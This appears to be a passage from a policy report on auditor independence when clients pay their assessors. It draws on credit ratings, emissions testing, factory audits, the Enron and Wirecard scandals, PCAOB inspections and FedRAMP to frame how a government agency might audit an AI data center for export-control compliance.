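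Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks pooled home loans, sold the right to the repayments in slices, and paid credit-rating agencies to rate the slices. The agencies rated many of them triple-A. A few banks arranged most of these deals, so an agency that upset one bank risked losing dozens of fees. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the panel that Congress set up to investigate the crisis, reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Moody's employees had testified that the company pushed them to chase revenue and market share after it went public.

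The fee was only one cause of the credit-rating agencies' errors. The agencies also relied on models that treated a nationwide fall in house prices as very unlikely, and an unbiased agency using the same models would have been wrong too. To isolate the effect of payment, a study would ideally compare the same agency's bond ratings when issuers paid with its ratings when investors paid, and use a second agency as a control.

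The credit rating agency Moody's started charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, so a change in the economy can't explain the rise.

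The average increase in S&P's ratings was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimated that this saved a typical issuer $51,000 a year in interest, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars. The increase appeared only in bonds where S&P had more to gain from a generous rating, either because the issuer was likely to pay higher fees or because its weaker credit gave it more need of a good rating.

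An agency paid by the issuer could have a legitimate reason to give some bonds higher grades, because the issuer may also show it confidential information. That might happen most with weak borrowers, about whom outsiders know least. The example site has the same trade-off, since an auditor hired by the operator may get access to rooms and records that a stranger would not. But access to information doesn't so easily explain the link with high fees.

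Competition seems to make the problem worse, though the evidence is disputed. Moody's and S&P had long dominated the credit rating market when Fitch became a serious competitor. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings*, found that as Fitch gained ground, Moody's and S&P's ratings rose, matched market interest rates less closely and became worse at predicting default.

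Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings*, re-examined Fitch's effect on corporate bond ratings. Fitch's market share and ratings both varied by industry, possibly for reasons unrelated to competition. After accounting for these industry differences, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined government bonds from 2000 to 2016 and found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. The case that S&P's ratings rose because it changed who paid for them is therefore stronger than the case that an extra competitor raises all agencies' ratings.

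*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models a market in which one rating agency can serve investors better than two. An agency privately assesses a bond and offers the issuer a rating for a fee. The issuer sees the rating first and pays only if it wants to publish it. A second agency lets the issuer buy the more favourable of two ratings, so the extra opinion mostly helps the issuer rather than investors. The agencies inflate their ratings when many investors accept them without question and when being caught would do the agencies little harm, as in a boom. BIS should look for both conditions in its own handling of audit reports.

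### When reputation keeps raters honest

The rating agencies' standard defence, which appears in *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, is that their whole business depends on investors' trust, so no single fee could be worth losing it. DeAngelo makes the same argument about large auditors. The defence is serious, and it may explain why S&P's ratings rose by only a fifth of a grade in the 1970s.

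This check fails, however, when the people meant to punish a poor-quality rating don't want to. In 2007 the chief executive of Moody's, Raymond McDaniel, suggested in a memorandum that competition between agencies may penalize quality, according to *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014), an essay published by Competition Policy International. The essay quotes the observation that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", since issuers want high ratings and investors who already own a bond don't want to see it downgraded.

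Reputation is also weak protection when errors are discovered late, or when every agency makes the same error. After 2008, investors had good reason to distrust Moody's, but S&P had made similar mistakes, so investors had no obviously better agency to switch to.

Regulators can also weaken the demand for accurate ratings. If the law lets a bank hold less capital against a highly rated bond, the bank will want the rating whether or not it is accurate. According to *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical paper, regulators' reliance on ratings probably distorted them more than the issuer-pays arrangement did. In its model, issuer-paid ratings are efficient if the issuer must disclose them, but misleading if it can hide the ones it dislikes. Requiring the example site's operator to disclose every auditor it had approached would follow the same logic and cost almost nothing.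 But BIS would itself be relying on the audits it requires, which could distort audit reports in the same way.

### The plan to assign raters

Congress came close to taking the choice of rater away from issuers. In May 2010 the Senate voted for an amendment by Senator Al Franken to create a board that would assign an agency to rate each new security built from mortgages or similar loans. Under that system, an agency could not have won a deal by promising a high grade.

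After negotiations with the House, Congress left the plan out of the final Dodd-Frank Act. It instead told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea and to set up an assignment system unless it found a better alternative. SEC staff sent Congress a report in December 2012 that discussed several options but did not propose the board, and the commission held a public discussion in May 2013. The SEC has not adopted an assignment system, and issuers still choose who rates them.

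Congress and the SEC made smaller changes. The act told federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules, which addresses official reliance on ratings. An SEC rule requires the bank arranging a deal to share the data it gives its chosen agency with other agencies that ask, so that a rival can publish a second opinion. This resembles a back-check, except that nobody pays the rival.

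*Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) gives some reason for caution about the plan. Lucas accepted that issuers shop for high grades and that agencies inflate them to win business. But he argued from a historical test that removing this incentive would not be enough to make ratings accurate, and suggested that revenue from investors might help more. Removing an agency's reason to flatter the issuer, as assignment does, gives it no particular reason to work hard.

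Payment by investors can bias judgment too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarizes preliminary evidence that rating agencies paid by investors favor their clients' positions. The bias was smaller for companies whose investors were more sophisticated and so better able to spot it. At the example site, having the chip exporter pay for the audit instead of the operator would create the same problem, because the exporter wants to keep selling chips.

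### Vehicle tests in New York and Chile

Testing cars for pollution resembles inspecting a data center more than rating a bond does. The owner pays, the public bears the harm if a dirty car passes, and the government relies on the result. In New York, private garages do the testing, and the state fixes the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Because the garages can't compete on price, leniency is one of the few ways they can attract customers.

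Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year. The station then lost repair and servicing work as well as the test fee, and that work was worth far more. For a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, it came to more than $2,200 a year at a typical gross margin of 50%, which made it worth about 40 times the most expensive test to the station.

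Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a testing station's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Because 93% of cars passed anyway, this means that about one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed passed. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of city governments and universities, had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when competitors were nearby. Leniency also grew most for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, which fits the suspicion that a data-center auditor would become lenient about who owns the customers before it became lenient about chip counts.

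New stations responded to competition with more leniency than established ones. If BIS created an audit requirement, auditors could be similarly lenient, because every firm would at first be new to the market and looking for clients.

Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, think the New York effect is small because competition among the many existing stations had already done most of the damage. They studied Chile, where the government decides how many companies may test cars in each local market, and about half the markets had only one. Using more than 15 million inspections of older cars, they tracked what happened to existing companies when the government let in another.

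Overall pass rates at car inspection stations rose by nearly 10 percentage points around the time a new competitor opened. The pass rate for the pollution test alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations failed about half as many cars. The increase was largest where a monopoly ended, and it began at least six months before the competitor opened, apparently because the existing company wanted a reputation for easy passes by the time its customers had a choice. Air pollution near these markets rose by about 20%.

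Barahona and colleagues also explained why heavier penalties might not solve the problem. The government could already take away a company's right to operate, and they doubted that any harsher threat would be believable. A lenient station is also harder to pick out when its competitors are lenient too. If that holds for data centers, p in the formula would fall as bad practice spread.

### Factory audits that the supplier pays for

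Large clothing and toy brands hire auditors to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits, which one large auditing firm carried out at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. The brand paid for some of the audits, and the factory or its agent paid for others.

Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory's side paid, an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5. The comparison was between audits of the same factory, after allowing for the year, the size of the audit team and whether the visit was a surprise. The brand nearly always decided who paid, and the auditing firm's managers said this decision was unrelated to the factory's behavior. It is therefore unlikely that the difference arose because factories with fewer violations were the ones paying.

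The study counts the violations auditors found without knowing how many there really were, and it can't show whether the 0.6 fewer violations found when the factory paid were serious or minor. Each extra training course taken by the best-trained member of the team was associated with about 0.14 more violations found, so four or five courses would roughly make up for the effect of the factory paying. A returning auditor found 4% fewer violations than a team new to the factory.

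The 8% drop in the factory audits is modest next to the near-halving of failures in Chile, but the studies measured different things. In most of the factory audits, the supplier paid but had not chosen the terms. The same firm did all of those audits, so none of the effect reflects suppliers switching to a more lenient auditor, whereas Chilean drivers could take their cars elsewhere. The example site's operator would both choose and pay its auditor, so the factory figure is probably closer to a minimum than to a forecast for that site.

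## How the Enron and Wirecard audits failed

The studies of ratings, vehicle tests and factories measured average leniency over thousands of decisions. The Enron and Wirecard collapses allow a closer look at individual auditors. Enron, based in Houston, went bankrupt in December 2001, and Wirecard, a payments company based near Munich, filed for insolvency in June 2020. Arthur Andersen had approved Enron's accounts every year, and EY had approved Wirecard's for about a decade. Both auditors were among the few firms that audited most of the world's large companies.

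### Arthur Andersen's decisions at Enron

Enron told its shareholders that it paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, of which $25 million was for the audit and $27 million was for other services. The other services included advice on partnerships that Andersen's own auditors then had to judge. Andersen earned $5.7 million for that advice, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002).

Enron used the partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Accounting rules at the time let a company leave a partnership off its balance sheet if an outside investor controlled it and had put in money worth at least 3% of the partnership's assets. Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran several of the partnerships. Democracy Now! reported that he earned at least $30 million from them and that Enron never told its shareholders.

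Enron set up one group of these entities, the Raptors, to insure itself against falls in the value of its investments. But the Raptors' main asset was Enron's own stock, so if the investments and the stock fell together, the Raptors could not pay. Such transactions inflated Enron's reported earnings by almost $1 billion in the year to September 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*.

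Andersen's staff recognized early that Enron's accounting was risky. In February 1999 David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, wrote in his notes for a meeting with the audit committee of Enron's board that many of the company's accounting choices "push limits", though Andersen accepted them all. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations made the notes public. Carl Bass, a member of the internal group that Andersen's audit teams consulted on hard questions, later objected to the accounting for the Raptors. The Enron audit team overruled him, and in 2001, after Enron complained, Andersen took him off Enron matters.

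In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They decided they had the right people and processes to manage the risk. The email recording the discussion mentioned concerns about how Enron disclosed Fastow's partnerships and noted that fees could reach $100 million a year. A week later, an Andersen partner told Enron's audit committee that the firm had reviewed whether the disclosure was adequate and would sign off.

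Fear of losing the client and income from other services both fit this sequence. Yet Andersen as a whole had good reason to be strict, since the $52 million was only about 0.6% of its worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion. By DeAngelo's argument about reputation, a firm with so much else to lose should report what it finds. But the partners who made the decisions had different stakes, because Enron was the Houston office's largest client and Duncan's career depended on it. The L in the formula p × L is therefore partly the loss to the person who signs. A big audit firm's reputation gives BIS little protection at the example site if the partner who signs earns most of his bonus from that operator.

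The conflict of interest explains only part of the failure. The Chewco partnership failed the 3% test because Enron's side had secretly backed about half of its supposedly outside money, and Andersen told Congress that Enron had hidden this. A government inspector reading the same papers could have missed it too. The 3% rule was also so loose that an auditor could apply it honestly and still approve a partnership whose main purpose was to conceal debt.

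Enron's board commissioned the investigation that did most to assign blame for the collapse. In *Report of Investigation*, Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) concluded that Andersen "did not fulfill its professional responsibilities". Andersen called the report a self-review that shifted blame away from the directors, and Andersen (2002) blamed the collapse on "poor business decisions" by Enron's executives and board. The firm had a point, since Winokur had been an Enron director while Enron's partnerships grew. Andersen's own emails are better evidence because they don't depend on the investigators' good faith.

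### The shredding and the end of Andersen

In October 2001, as the SEC began asking Enron questions, a lawyer at Andersen reminded the Enron audit team of the firm's policy on discarding documents. Duncan's staff started shredding and stopped only in November, after the SEC's subpoena arrived. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing (2002), members heard that the destruction had been "systematic" but that Andersen had disclosed it voluntarily.

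Prosecutors indicted Andersen in March 2002, and a jury convicted it of obstruction in June. The firm gave up its licences to audit public companies, and about 28,000 people in the United States lost their jobs there. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but the firm had already collapsed.

By the time Andersen shredded its Enron documents, it was protecting itself rather than its client, so a different payer would not have prevented the shredding. To guard against this, an audit clause for the example site could require the auditor to send BIS its serial-number lists, photographs and usage logs as it collects them, so that the auditor never holds the only copy.

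### EY's decisions at Wirecard

Wirecard handled card payments for shops and websites. In countries where it had no licence, it claimed that partner companies did the processing and owed it commissions. Prosecutors say Wirecard booked most of its invented business through three such partners, in Singapore, Dubai and the Philippines, according to finanzen.at's report on the criminal trial, *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (2026).

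Wirecard told EY that the commissions were building up in accounts that a trustee held for it, first in Singapore and later in the Philippines. The balances in those accounts were some of the most important evidence that the business existed, because if the cash was real, the customers probably were too.

Confirming a bank balance is a routine step in an audit. The auditor writes to the bank at an address it has found for itself, and the bank replies directly to the auditor, so the client never handles the answer. After Wirecard collapsed, the Financial Times reported that EY had not done this with the Singapore bank for the 2016 to 2018 accounts, and had instead accepted documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard.

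In 2016 an EY employee also wrote to the firm alleging fraud by Wirecard managers over an acquisition in India. EY opened a forensic inquiry, let it end in 2018 without resolving the allegations, and continued to approve Wirecard's accounts.

In October 2019 the Financial Times published documents suggesting that much of the partner business was fictitious, and Wirecard's supervisory board hired a rival firm, KPMG, to carry out a special audit. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not establish whether the partner revenues for 2016 to 2018 were real, because it had not obtained the records it needed. It also lacked reliable evidence for about €1 billion supposedly held in trust. Wirecard presented the report as clearing the company.

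In June 2020 two Philippine banks told EY that documents in their names were false, and EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts. Wirecard then announced that about €1.9 billion in foreign trust accounts was "highly unlikely" to exist (Degen, 2026), and filed for insolvency within days. According to recent trial reports, the missing balance was €1.7 billion. Judges have shown the defendants sham contracts and forged account balances, and one defendant, who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai, has confirmed the prosecutors' version of events.

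EY said in 2020 that it was the victim of an elaborate fraud, with accomplices in several countries, designed to deceive auditors. The forgeries support that. But the forged trustee letters worked only because EY accepted letters from trustees as evidence, and the deception ended quickly once EY pressed the banks directly.

### What EY's fee can explain

EY's failure is harder to blame on fees than Andersen's was. Nobody has published an email in which EY's partners weighed Wirecard's fees against its risks, and other services don't seem to have played the part they did at Enron. The fee may explain why EY kept asking politely for four years, but it explains less well why the auditors skipped the standard step of confirming balances directly with the bank. Moore and colleagues found bias in judgments where the rules gave no clear answer, but it is clear whether a bank has confirmed a balance.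 An auditor on a government salary who accepted the trustee's letter would have made the same mistake.

KPMG's work further complicates the argument about payment, because Wirecard paid for it too, yet KPMG refused to vouch for the money. The supervisory board had hired KPMG for a single, closely watched job, so the firm had little future profit from the client to protect, and it was looking for the problem that journalists had described. Even so, KPMG reported only that it could not verify the revenues, and Wirecard survived another two months.

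At the example site, BIS could require the operator to pay for a one-off audit by a second firm whenever a credible allegation appears. BIS would have to decide in advance that "unable to verify" counts as a failed audit. Otherwise an operator could claim that the audit had cleared it when evidence was missing, as Wirecard did.

### How Germany's regulators treated Wirecard and its critics

BaFin, the German financial regulator, was independent of Wirecard in that Wirecard did not choose it, but it still sided with the company for more than a year. In February 2019, after the Financial Times reported suspected accounting fraud at Wirecard's Singapore office, BaFin banned investors from taking new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists on suspicion of market manipulation. Prosecutors dropped the case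 in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

Several factors weakened oversight of Wirecard. BaFin treated it as a technology company and directly supervised only its banking subsidiary, leaving the group's accounts to a private panel with few staff. Wirecard was also a rare German success in technology, and it was easy to blame foreign speculators for its troubles. These factors could weaken oversight without any payment to the regulator. However, the head of Apas, the separate agency that oversees auditors, traded Wirecard shares while his agency was looking into EY's audits, and lost his post when that came out.

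If a newspaper reported that accelerators had left the example site, host-government officials who had staked national prestige on the project might repeat BaFin's mistake and investigate the newspaper. A drafter can allow for this by letting the site's employees and the auditor's staff report to BIS without going through the operator, the audit firm or the host government.

### Sanctions and lawsuits against EY

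Apas imposed its penalties in April 2023, nearly three years after Wirecard's collapse. It fined EY €500,000 for breaches of duty in the 2016, 2017 and 2018 audits and barred it for two years from taking on new clients of public interest, mainly listed companies and financial institutions. EY could renew contracts with existing clients, according to Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*. Five current and former auditors faced fines of between €23,000 and €300,000, according to Compliance Chief 360's *EY Germany Fined Over Wirecard Audits*. Apas made no formal finding on whether EY had acted intentionally or negligently, according to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023).

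A fine of €500,000 is small next to a missing €1.9 billion. The exemption for existing clients also suggests how hard it is to punish a very large auditor. Andersen's collapse left four firms that could audit the biggest companies, and destroying another would leave three. Barahona and colleagues had the same doubt about Chile's vehicle testers. In Germany, clients imposed part of the penalty when Commerzbank and the state development bank KfW moved their audits to other firms.

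The lawsuits against EY seek much larger sums. Wirecard's insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé, sued for €1.5 billion in December 2023, and a second suit seeks more than €700 million for about 13,000 investors, according to BR24's *Klagen gegen EY im Wirecard-Bilanzskandal eingereicht* (2023). Investors are suing EY partly because it can pay, while Wirecard's former managers probably cannot.

Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, has since helped the administrator but set back the investors. In December 2025 it ruled that EY must let the administrator inspect its audit files (SZA, *Federal Court of Justice rules on auditors' duty to inform*, 2026). The ruling came five and a half years after the insolvency, which is another reason to give BIS the working papers from the start.

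In October 2026 news came that the same court had kept EY out of the investors' model case, a procedure that settles common questions for many claimants. Such a case can cover only false information to the capital market, and Wirecard, not EY, had published the accounts, according to the dpa-AFX report *Wirecard-Skandal*. Investors can still sue EY individually for breaching its duties as an auditor. The court indicated that they would have to prove intentional and immoral harm, according to *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026), a statement by the claimants' lawyers, Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach. The lawyers think they can meet that test and hope to finish the cases in 2027.

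The criminal court plans to give its verdict on Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, on 14 January 2027, though finanzen.ch's *Wirecard* (2026) warned of possible delays. Braun denies any part in the fraud.

### The operator's spreadsheet and the trustee's letter

At the example site, the operator's spreadsheet of serial numbers corresponds to the trustee's letter. For most of the accelerators, the auditor can match the exporter's list against the racks instead of relying on the spreadsheet.

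The audit is weakest at checking equipment recorded as off site. Suppose the operator's records show 500 of the 35,000 accelerators at a repair depot in another country, and the depot has sent a confirming letter. A random sample of 300 serial numbers would include about four of the 500. If the auditor accepts the letter as proof of where those four are, the operator could have sold all 500 without the audit detecting it. At the 60,000 TPP each assumed earlier, the 500 would have two and a half times the computing power at which BIS's remote-access limit applies.

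Wirecard's fraud was concentrated where EY's evidence was weakest, and someone hiding a sale of chips would also choose a place where the evidence is weak. The auditor should therefore check every off-site chip and use random sampling only for the rest. It should get the depot's contact details from the chip manufacturer instead of the operator, ask the depot for the serial numbers without supplying them, and visit if there are many chips off-site.

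The chips can also supply evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's records. Nvidia's recent data-center accelerators hold a secret key that the company has certified. The auditor sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the auditor checks the signature against Nvidia's certificate. A chip in another country could still answer over a network, so the auditor has to connect to the server in the rack.

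The same principle applies to customers. To check who owns a customer, an auditor can order an extract from the company registry instead of relying on an ownership chart supplied by the client. But some registries only record what companies tell them, so even evidence the auditor obtains directly may come from the person with something to hide, as it did with Chewco.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

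The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's ban on selling other services to audit clients covers bookkeeping and the design of financial systems, among others. Whether consulting had compromised Andersen's independence was one of the questions that the Congressional Research Service (2002) raised when it compared the bills in July 2002, the month the act passed. Congress made two other changes that matter here, besides limiting how long one partner may lead an audit:

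- The audit committee, made up of directors independent of management, now hires, pays and oversees the auditor. It must also approve in advance most of the other services that the auditor may still sell.
- A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects the auditors of listed companies. It does so every year for firms with more than 100 such clients and at least every three years for the others.

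Enron already had an audit committee, and Andersen reported to it, so the act mainly gave an existing body more power. That works to the extent that the committee shares the interests of the people who rely on the audit. Directors represent the shareholders, who lose money if the accounts are false. The board of the example site's operator also represents shareholders, but they would profit from renting chips to a barred company as long as nobody noticed. Moving the choice of auditor from the operator's managers to its board would therefore copy the rule without its main benefit.

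The ban on auditors selling other services to their audit clients and the public inspections of auditors carry over better to data-center security audits. Regulators can write the ban in a sentence, and public inspections of auditors can work without shareholders.

### What inspections of auditors have found

PCAOB inspectors review an auditor's files to check whether it gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. When it didn't, they list the audit in Part I.A of their report. The opinion may still be correct. Inspectors choose most files because they look risky, so the share of inspected audits listed in Part I.A overstates how common the problem is among all audits.

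The table gives the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency, using figures from Ho and Flook (2026), *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

| Auditor | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Four largest firms together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
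| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

By 2023, two decades after the act, audit committees were hiring the auditors and consulting was restricted. Yet in about a quarter of the files inspectors opened at the four largest firms that year, the evidence didn't support the opinion. Independence rules evidently don't ensure that auditors collect enough evidence. The smaller firms did worse, which would matter for data centers if small security companies won most of the work. In 2025 the inspectors also faulted 66% of the brokerage audits they examined, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

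The fall in 2025 is hard to interpret. Among the four largest firms, the number of deficient audits dropped from 50 of 255 to 20 of 256. EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, is sceptical of the results in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). He calculated that the earlier trend pointed to a deficiency rate of 14% to 17%, and that chance alone would produce a drop as large as EY's about one time in 6,000.

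Kramer suspects that the inspectors have grown softer, but admits that this is speculation. The SEC under President Trump has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The fee that funds the PCAOB fell by 18.4% to $306 million, according to Canadian Accountant. Firms can also contest a draft report privately before publication, so outsiders can't know whether the board removed any findings.

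The timing counts against the new PCAOB chair, who took office only in February 2026. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) reported that the acting chair was already describing better preliminary results in 2025. The firms had probably improved somewhat before the new chair arrived, but this does not show what happened to the findings afterwards.

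According to Vien, in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*, the PCAOB also plans to look less at individual audits and more at each firm's system of quality control, and the SEC approved related rule changes on 2 November 2026. A good system can prevent errors across thousands of audits that inspectors never review. But Andersen's partners kept Enron as a client in 2001 because they were satisfied with their people and processes. An inspector who reviewed only the procedures of a data-center auditor could be just as satisfied with a firm that had never opened a server.

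In November 2026 the PCAOB also created five specialist enforcement units (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). It is too early to say whether they will make up for lighter inspections. A public inspector's strictness can change with the government that appoints its leaders, and so could that of an inspector of data-center auditors under BIS.

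### Warning signs the two cases share

Honest companies show some of these signs too, so they are reasons to look harder rather than grounds for an accusation.

- **The most important assets were out of the auditor's reach.** Enron's losses were in partnerships that its own finance chief ran, and Wirecard's cash was with a trustee in Asia. At the example site, this would be a growing number of accelerators in repair, in storage or at a "partner" facility.
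- **The client controlled the proof.** Enron kept Chewco's side agreements from Andersen, and EY took Wirecard's screenshots. The operator's version would be logs that arrive only as exported files, or an escort who chooses the aisle.
- **The auditor's own staff had objected.** Bass and EY's whistleblower were both right to be worried, and the published opinions gave no hint of either. BIS can ask to see every internal disagreement about an audit, including how the firm settled it and who made the decision.
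- **The company attacked people who asked questions.** Enron's chief executive swore at an analyst on a conference call in 2001 when he complained about not having a balance sheet. Wirecard accused journalists of working with speculators. An operator that threatens to sue over a request for usage logs, or asks for an auditor's replacement as Enron did with Bass, has given BIS a reason to send its own inspectors.

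## What existing security certifications do about assessors paid by their clients

If BIS wanted independent audits of sites like the example site, it would probably copy an existing scheme. Its rescinded AI Diffusion Rule borrowed assessors from FedRAMP, the US government's approval program for cloud services. A new rule could also copy CMMC, the Pentagon's certification scheme for contractors, or accept a SOC 2 report, which cloud companies commonly show their customers. In all three, the assessed company normally picks and pays the assessor. The schemes differ mainly in how they vet assessors and whether a government office sees the results.

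### How FedRAMP accredits and removes assessors

FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* traces the use of private assessors to the program's 2011 founding memorandum. A firm that wants to become an assessor starts at the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA), a private accreditor, and spends at least a year in its inspection program, according to A2LA. A2LA tests the staff's competence and checks the firm's procedures against ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies. If A2LA recommends the firm, FedRAMP decides whether to recognise it and add it to a public list.

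Cloud providers then choose, hire and pay a firm from the list. Most must do so at least once a year. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) also lets FedRAMP itself assess a provider, but calls this "extremely rare".

To stay on the list, an assessor has to meet several conditions that FedRAMP (2026) set out in its recognition rules:

- It must pass an A2LA review every year and a full reassessment every two years.
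- It must complete at least two assessments every two years.
- It must report any foreign ownership or influence every year, and any change in foreign ownership or control within 48 hours.
- It may not assess a cloud service within two years of giving advice on that same service.

The second condition dates from 2026, after some firms told FedRAMP that they paid for accreditation only to sell advice. They were using an independent inspector's credential to market consulting.

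The two-year ban on assessing a service after advising on it applies only to that service. If BIS copied the rule, an audit firm could design the defenses of the operator's second data center while auditing the example site. The rule also does not stop an assessor from selling advice after the assessment, so an operator could promise its auditor a consulting contract for the following year.

Before 2026, FedRAMP's *3PAO Obligations and Performance Standards* allowed Type A and Type C inspection bodies, as defined in ISO/IEC 17020, but not Type B, which covers in-house inspectors. Type A bodies do not design, supply or run the kind of thing they inspect. Type C bodies may do so if they keep that work separate from inspection, so a firm with a large consulting business could still qualify.

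If an assessor does poor work, FedRAMP can demand a corrective action plan or revoke the assessor's recognition. A firm that loses recognition twice can never regain it. FedRAMP also requires that assessments be "not influenced by provider demands", but it would have trouble proving that a provider's demands had influenced one.

### What FedRAMP changed in 2026

FedRAMP released its new rules on 24 June 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), the rules renamed third-party assessment organisations "independent assessors" and replaced the old High level with Class D. Existing providers must follow the new assessment rules starting with their first assessment completed after 1 January 2027.

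When FedRAMP itself makes the certification decision, the assessor no longer writes a separate report or recommends for or against certification, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*. This is the most important change for independence. The assessor instead gives its findings to the provider, which includes them in its own security record. When a federal agency sponsors the provider under the older process, the assessor usually still makes a recommendation.

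There is a good argument for dropping the recommendation. A favourable recommendation is what a provider most wants to buy, and without one FedRAMP has to look at the findings and decide for itself. But FedRAMP now receives those findings through the provider. The provider is not allowed to change their substance, and the assessor has to check that it hasn't. FedRAMP also expects the assessor to take part in its review and explain any concerns. These safeguards would work well if FedRAMP had enough staff to question every assessor. ProPublica reported in 2026 that FedRAMP had roughly two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million.

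FedRAMP also encourages assessors to write their summaries for "the best customer experience". The customer here is the provider.

Other changes would help at the example site. Assessors must examine the security measures themselves and not "simply review documentation or screenshots", which would have ruled out the kind of evidence EY accepted from Wirecard. Each assessment must also include anything that failed in the previous one.

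FedRAMP providers on the traditional track, which uses the NIST 800-53 controls, must have certain controls assessed every year and the rest at least once every three years. The yearly list includes equipment inventories and physical access but not staff screening, even for Class D. FedRAMP recommends testing everything each year but doesn't require it. An export audit that copied this minimum could leave the operator's background checks untested for three years.

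### The approval of Microsoft's GCC High

The best-documented failure of this system involves GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data. ProPublica reported on it using internal FedRAMP documents and interviews with seven current and former officials and contractors.

Microsoft hired two assessors, Coalfire and later Kratos. The Justice Department also reviewed the service and approved it for its own use in early 2020, and FedRAMP began its review that April. Reviewers asked for diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers, but never got the level of detail they requested.

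A former FedRAMP reviewer said both assessors privately admitted in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get enough information from Microsoft. FedRAMP had encouraged such private warnings because it knew assessors might not want to criticise a client openly. ProPublica reported that both firms recommended the service anyway.

Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft supplied all the required diagrams. Microsoft says it knows of no private warnings. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, said that assessors should record such problems as formal findings. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan because it thought the firm should push Microsoft harder. Kratos disagreed but gave some of its assessors more training.

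The claim about private warnings rests on a former reviewer whom ProPublica did not name. If it is accurate, the assessors told the government what they knew without the client seeing it and left it out of the reports that other agencies would read, as the theory of future client profit predicts.

FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023, after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions, and restarted it in 2024 under a new director. The new team examined only two of the many services in GCC High and reported a "lack of confidence" in assessing its security. FedRAMP still approved GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks, largely because several agencies already depended on it. The assessor's fee can't explain that decision, because the government employees who made it had no financial tie to Microsoft.

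BIS could face the same pressure at the example site. Once the operator has installed 35,000 accelerators and signed up customers, a bad audit would threaten a project worth billions and perhaps a diplomatic agreement. BIS could reduce the pressure by licensing 5,000 accelerators first and the other 30,000 only after a satisfactory audit.

GCC High also had a staffing problem that certification did not reveal. Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain it, although the Justice Department barred non-US citizens from such work. Justice officials learned this from ProPublica's reporting in 2025. Microsoft acknowledged that its written security plan for the department did not mention foreign engineers, but said it had told officials about them before 2020. It has since ended the practice in government systems. In an earlier article, a former Microsoft employee told ProPublica that the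 company's role in assessments was like "leading the witness".

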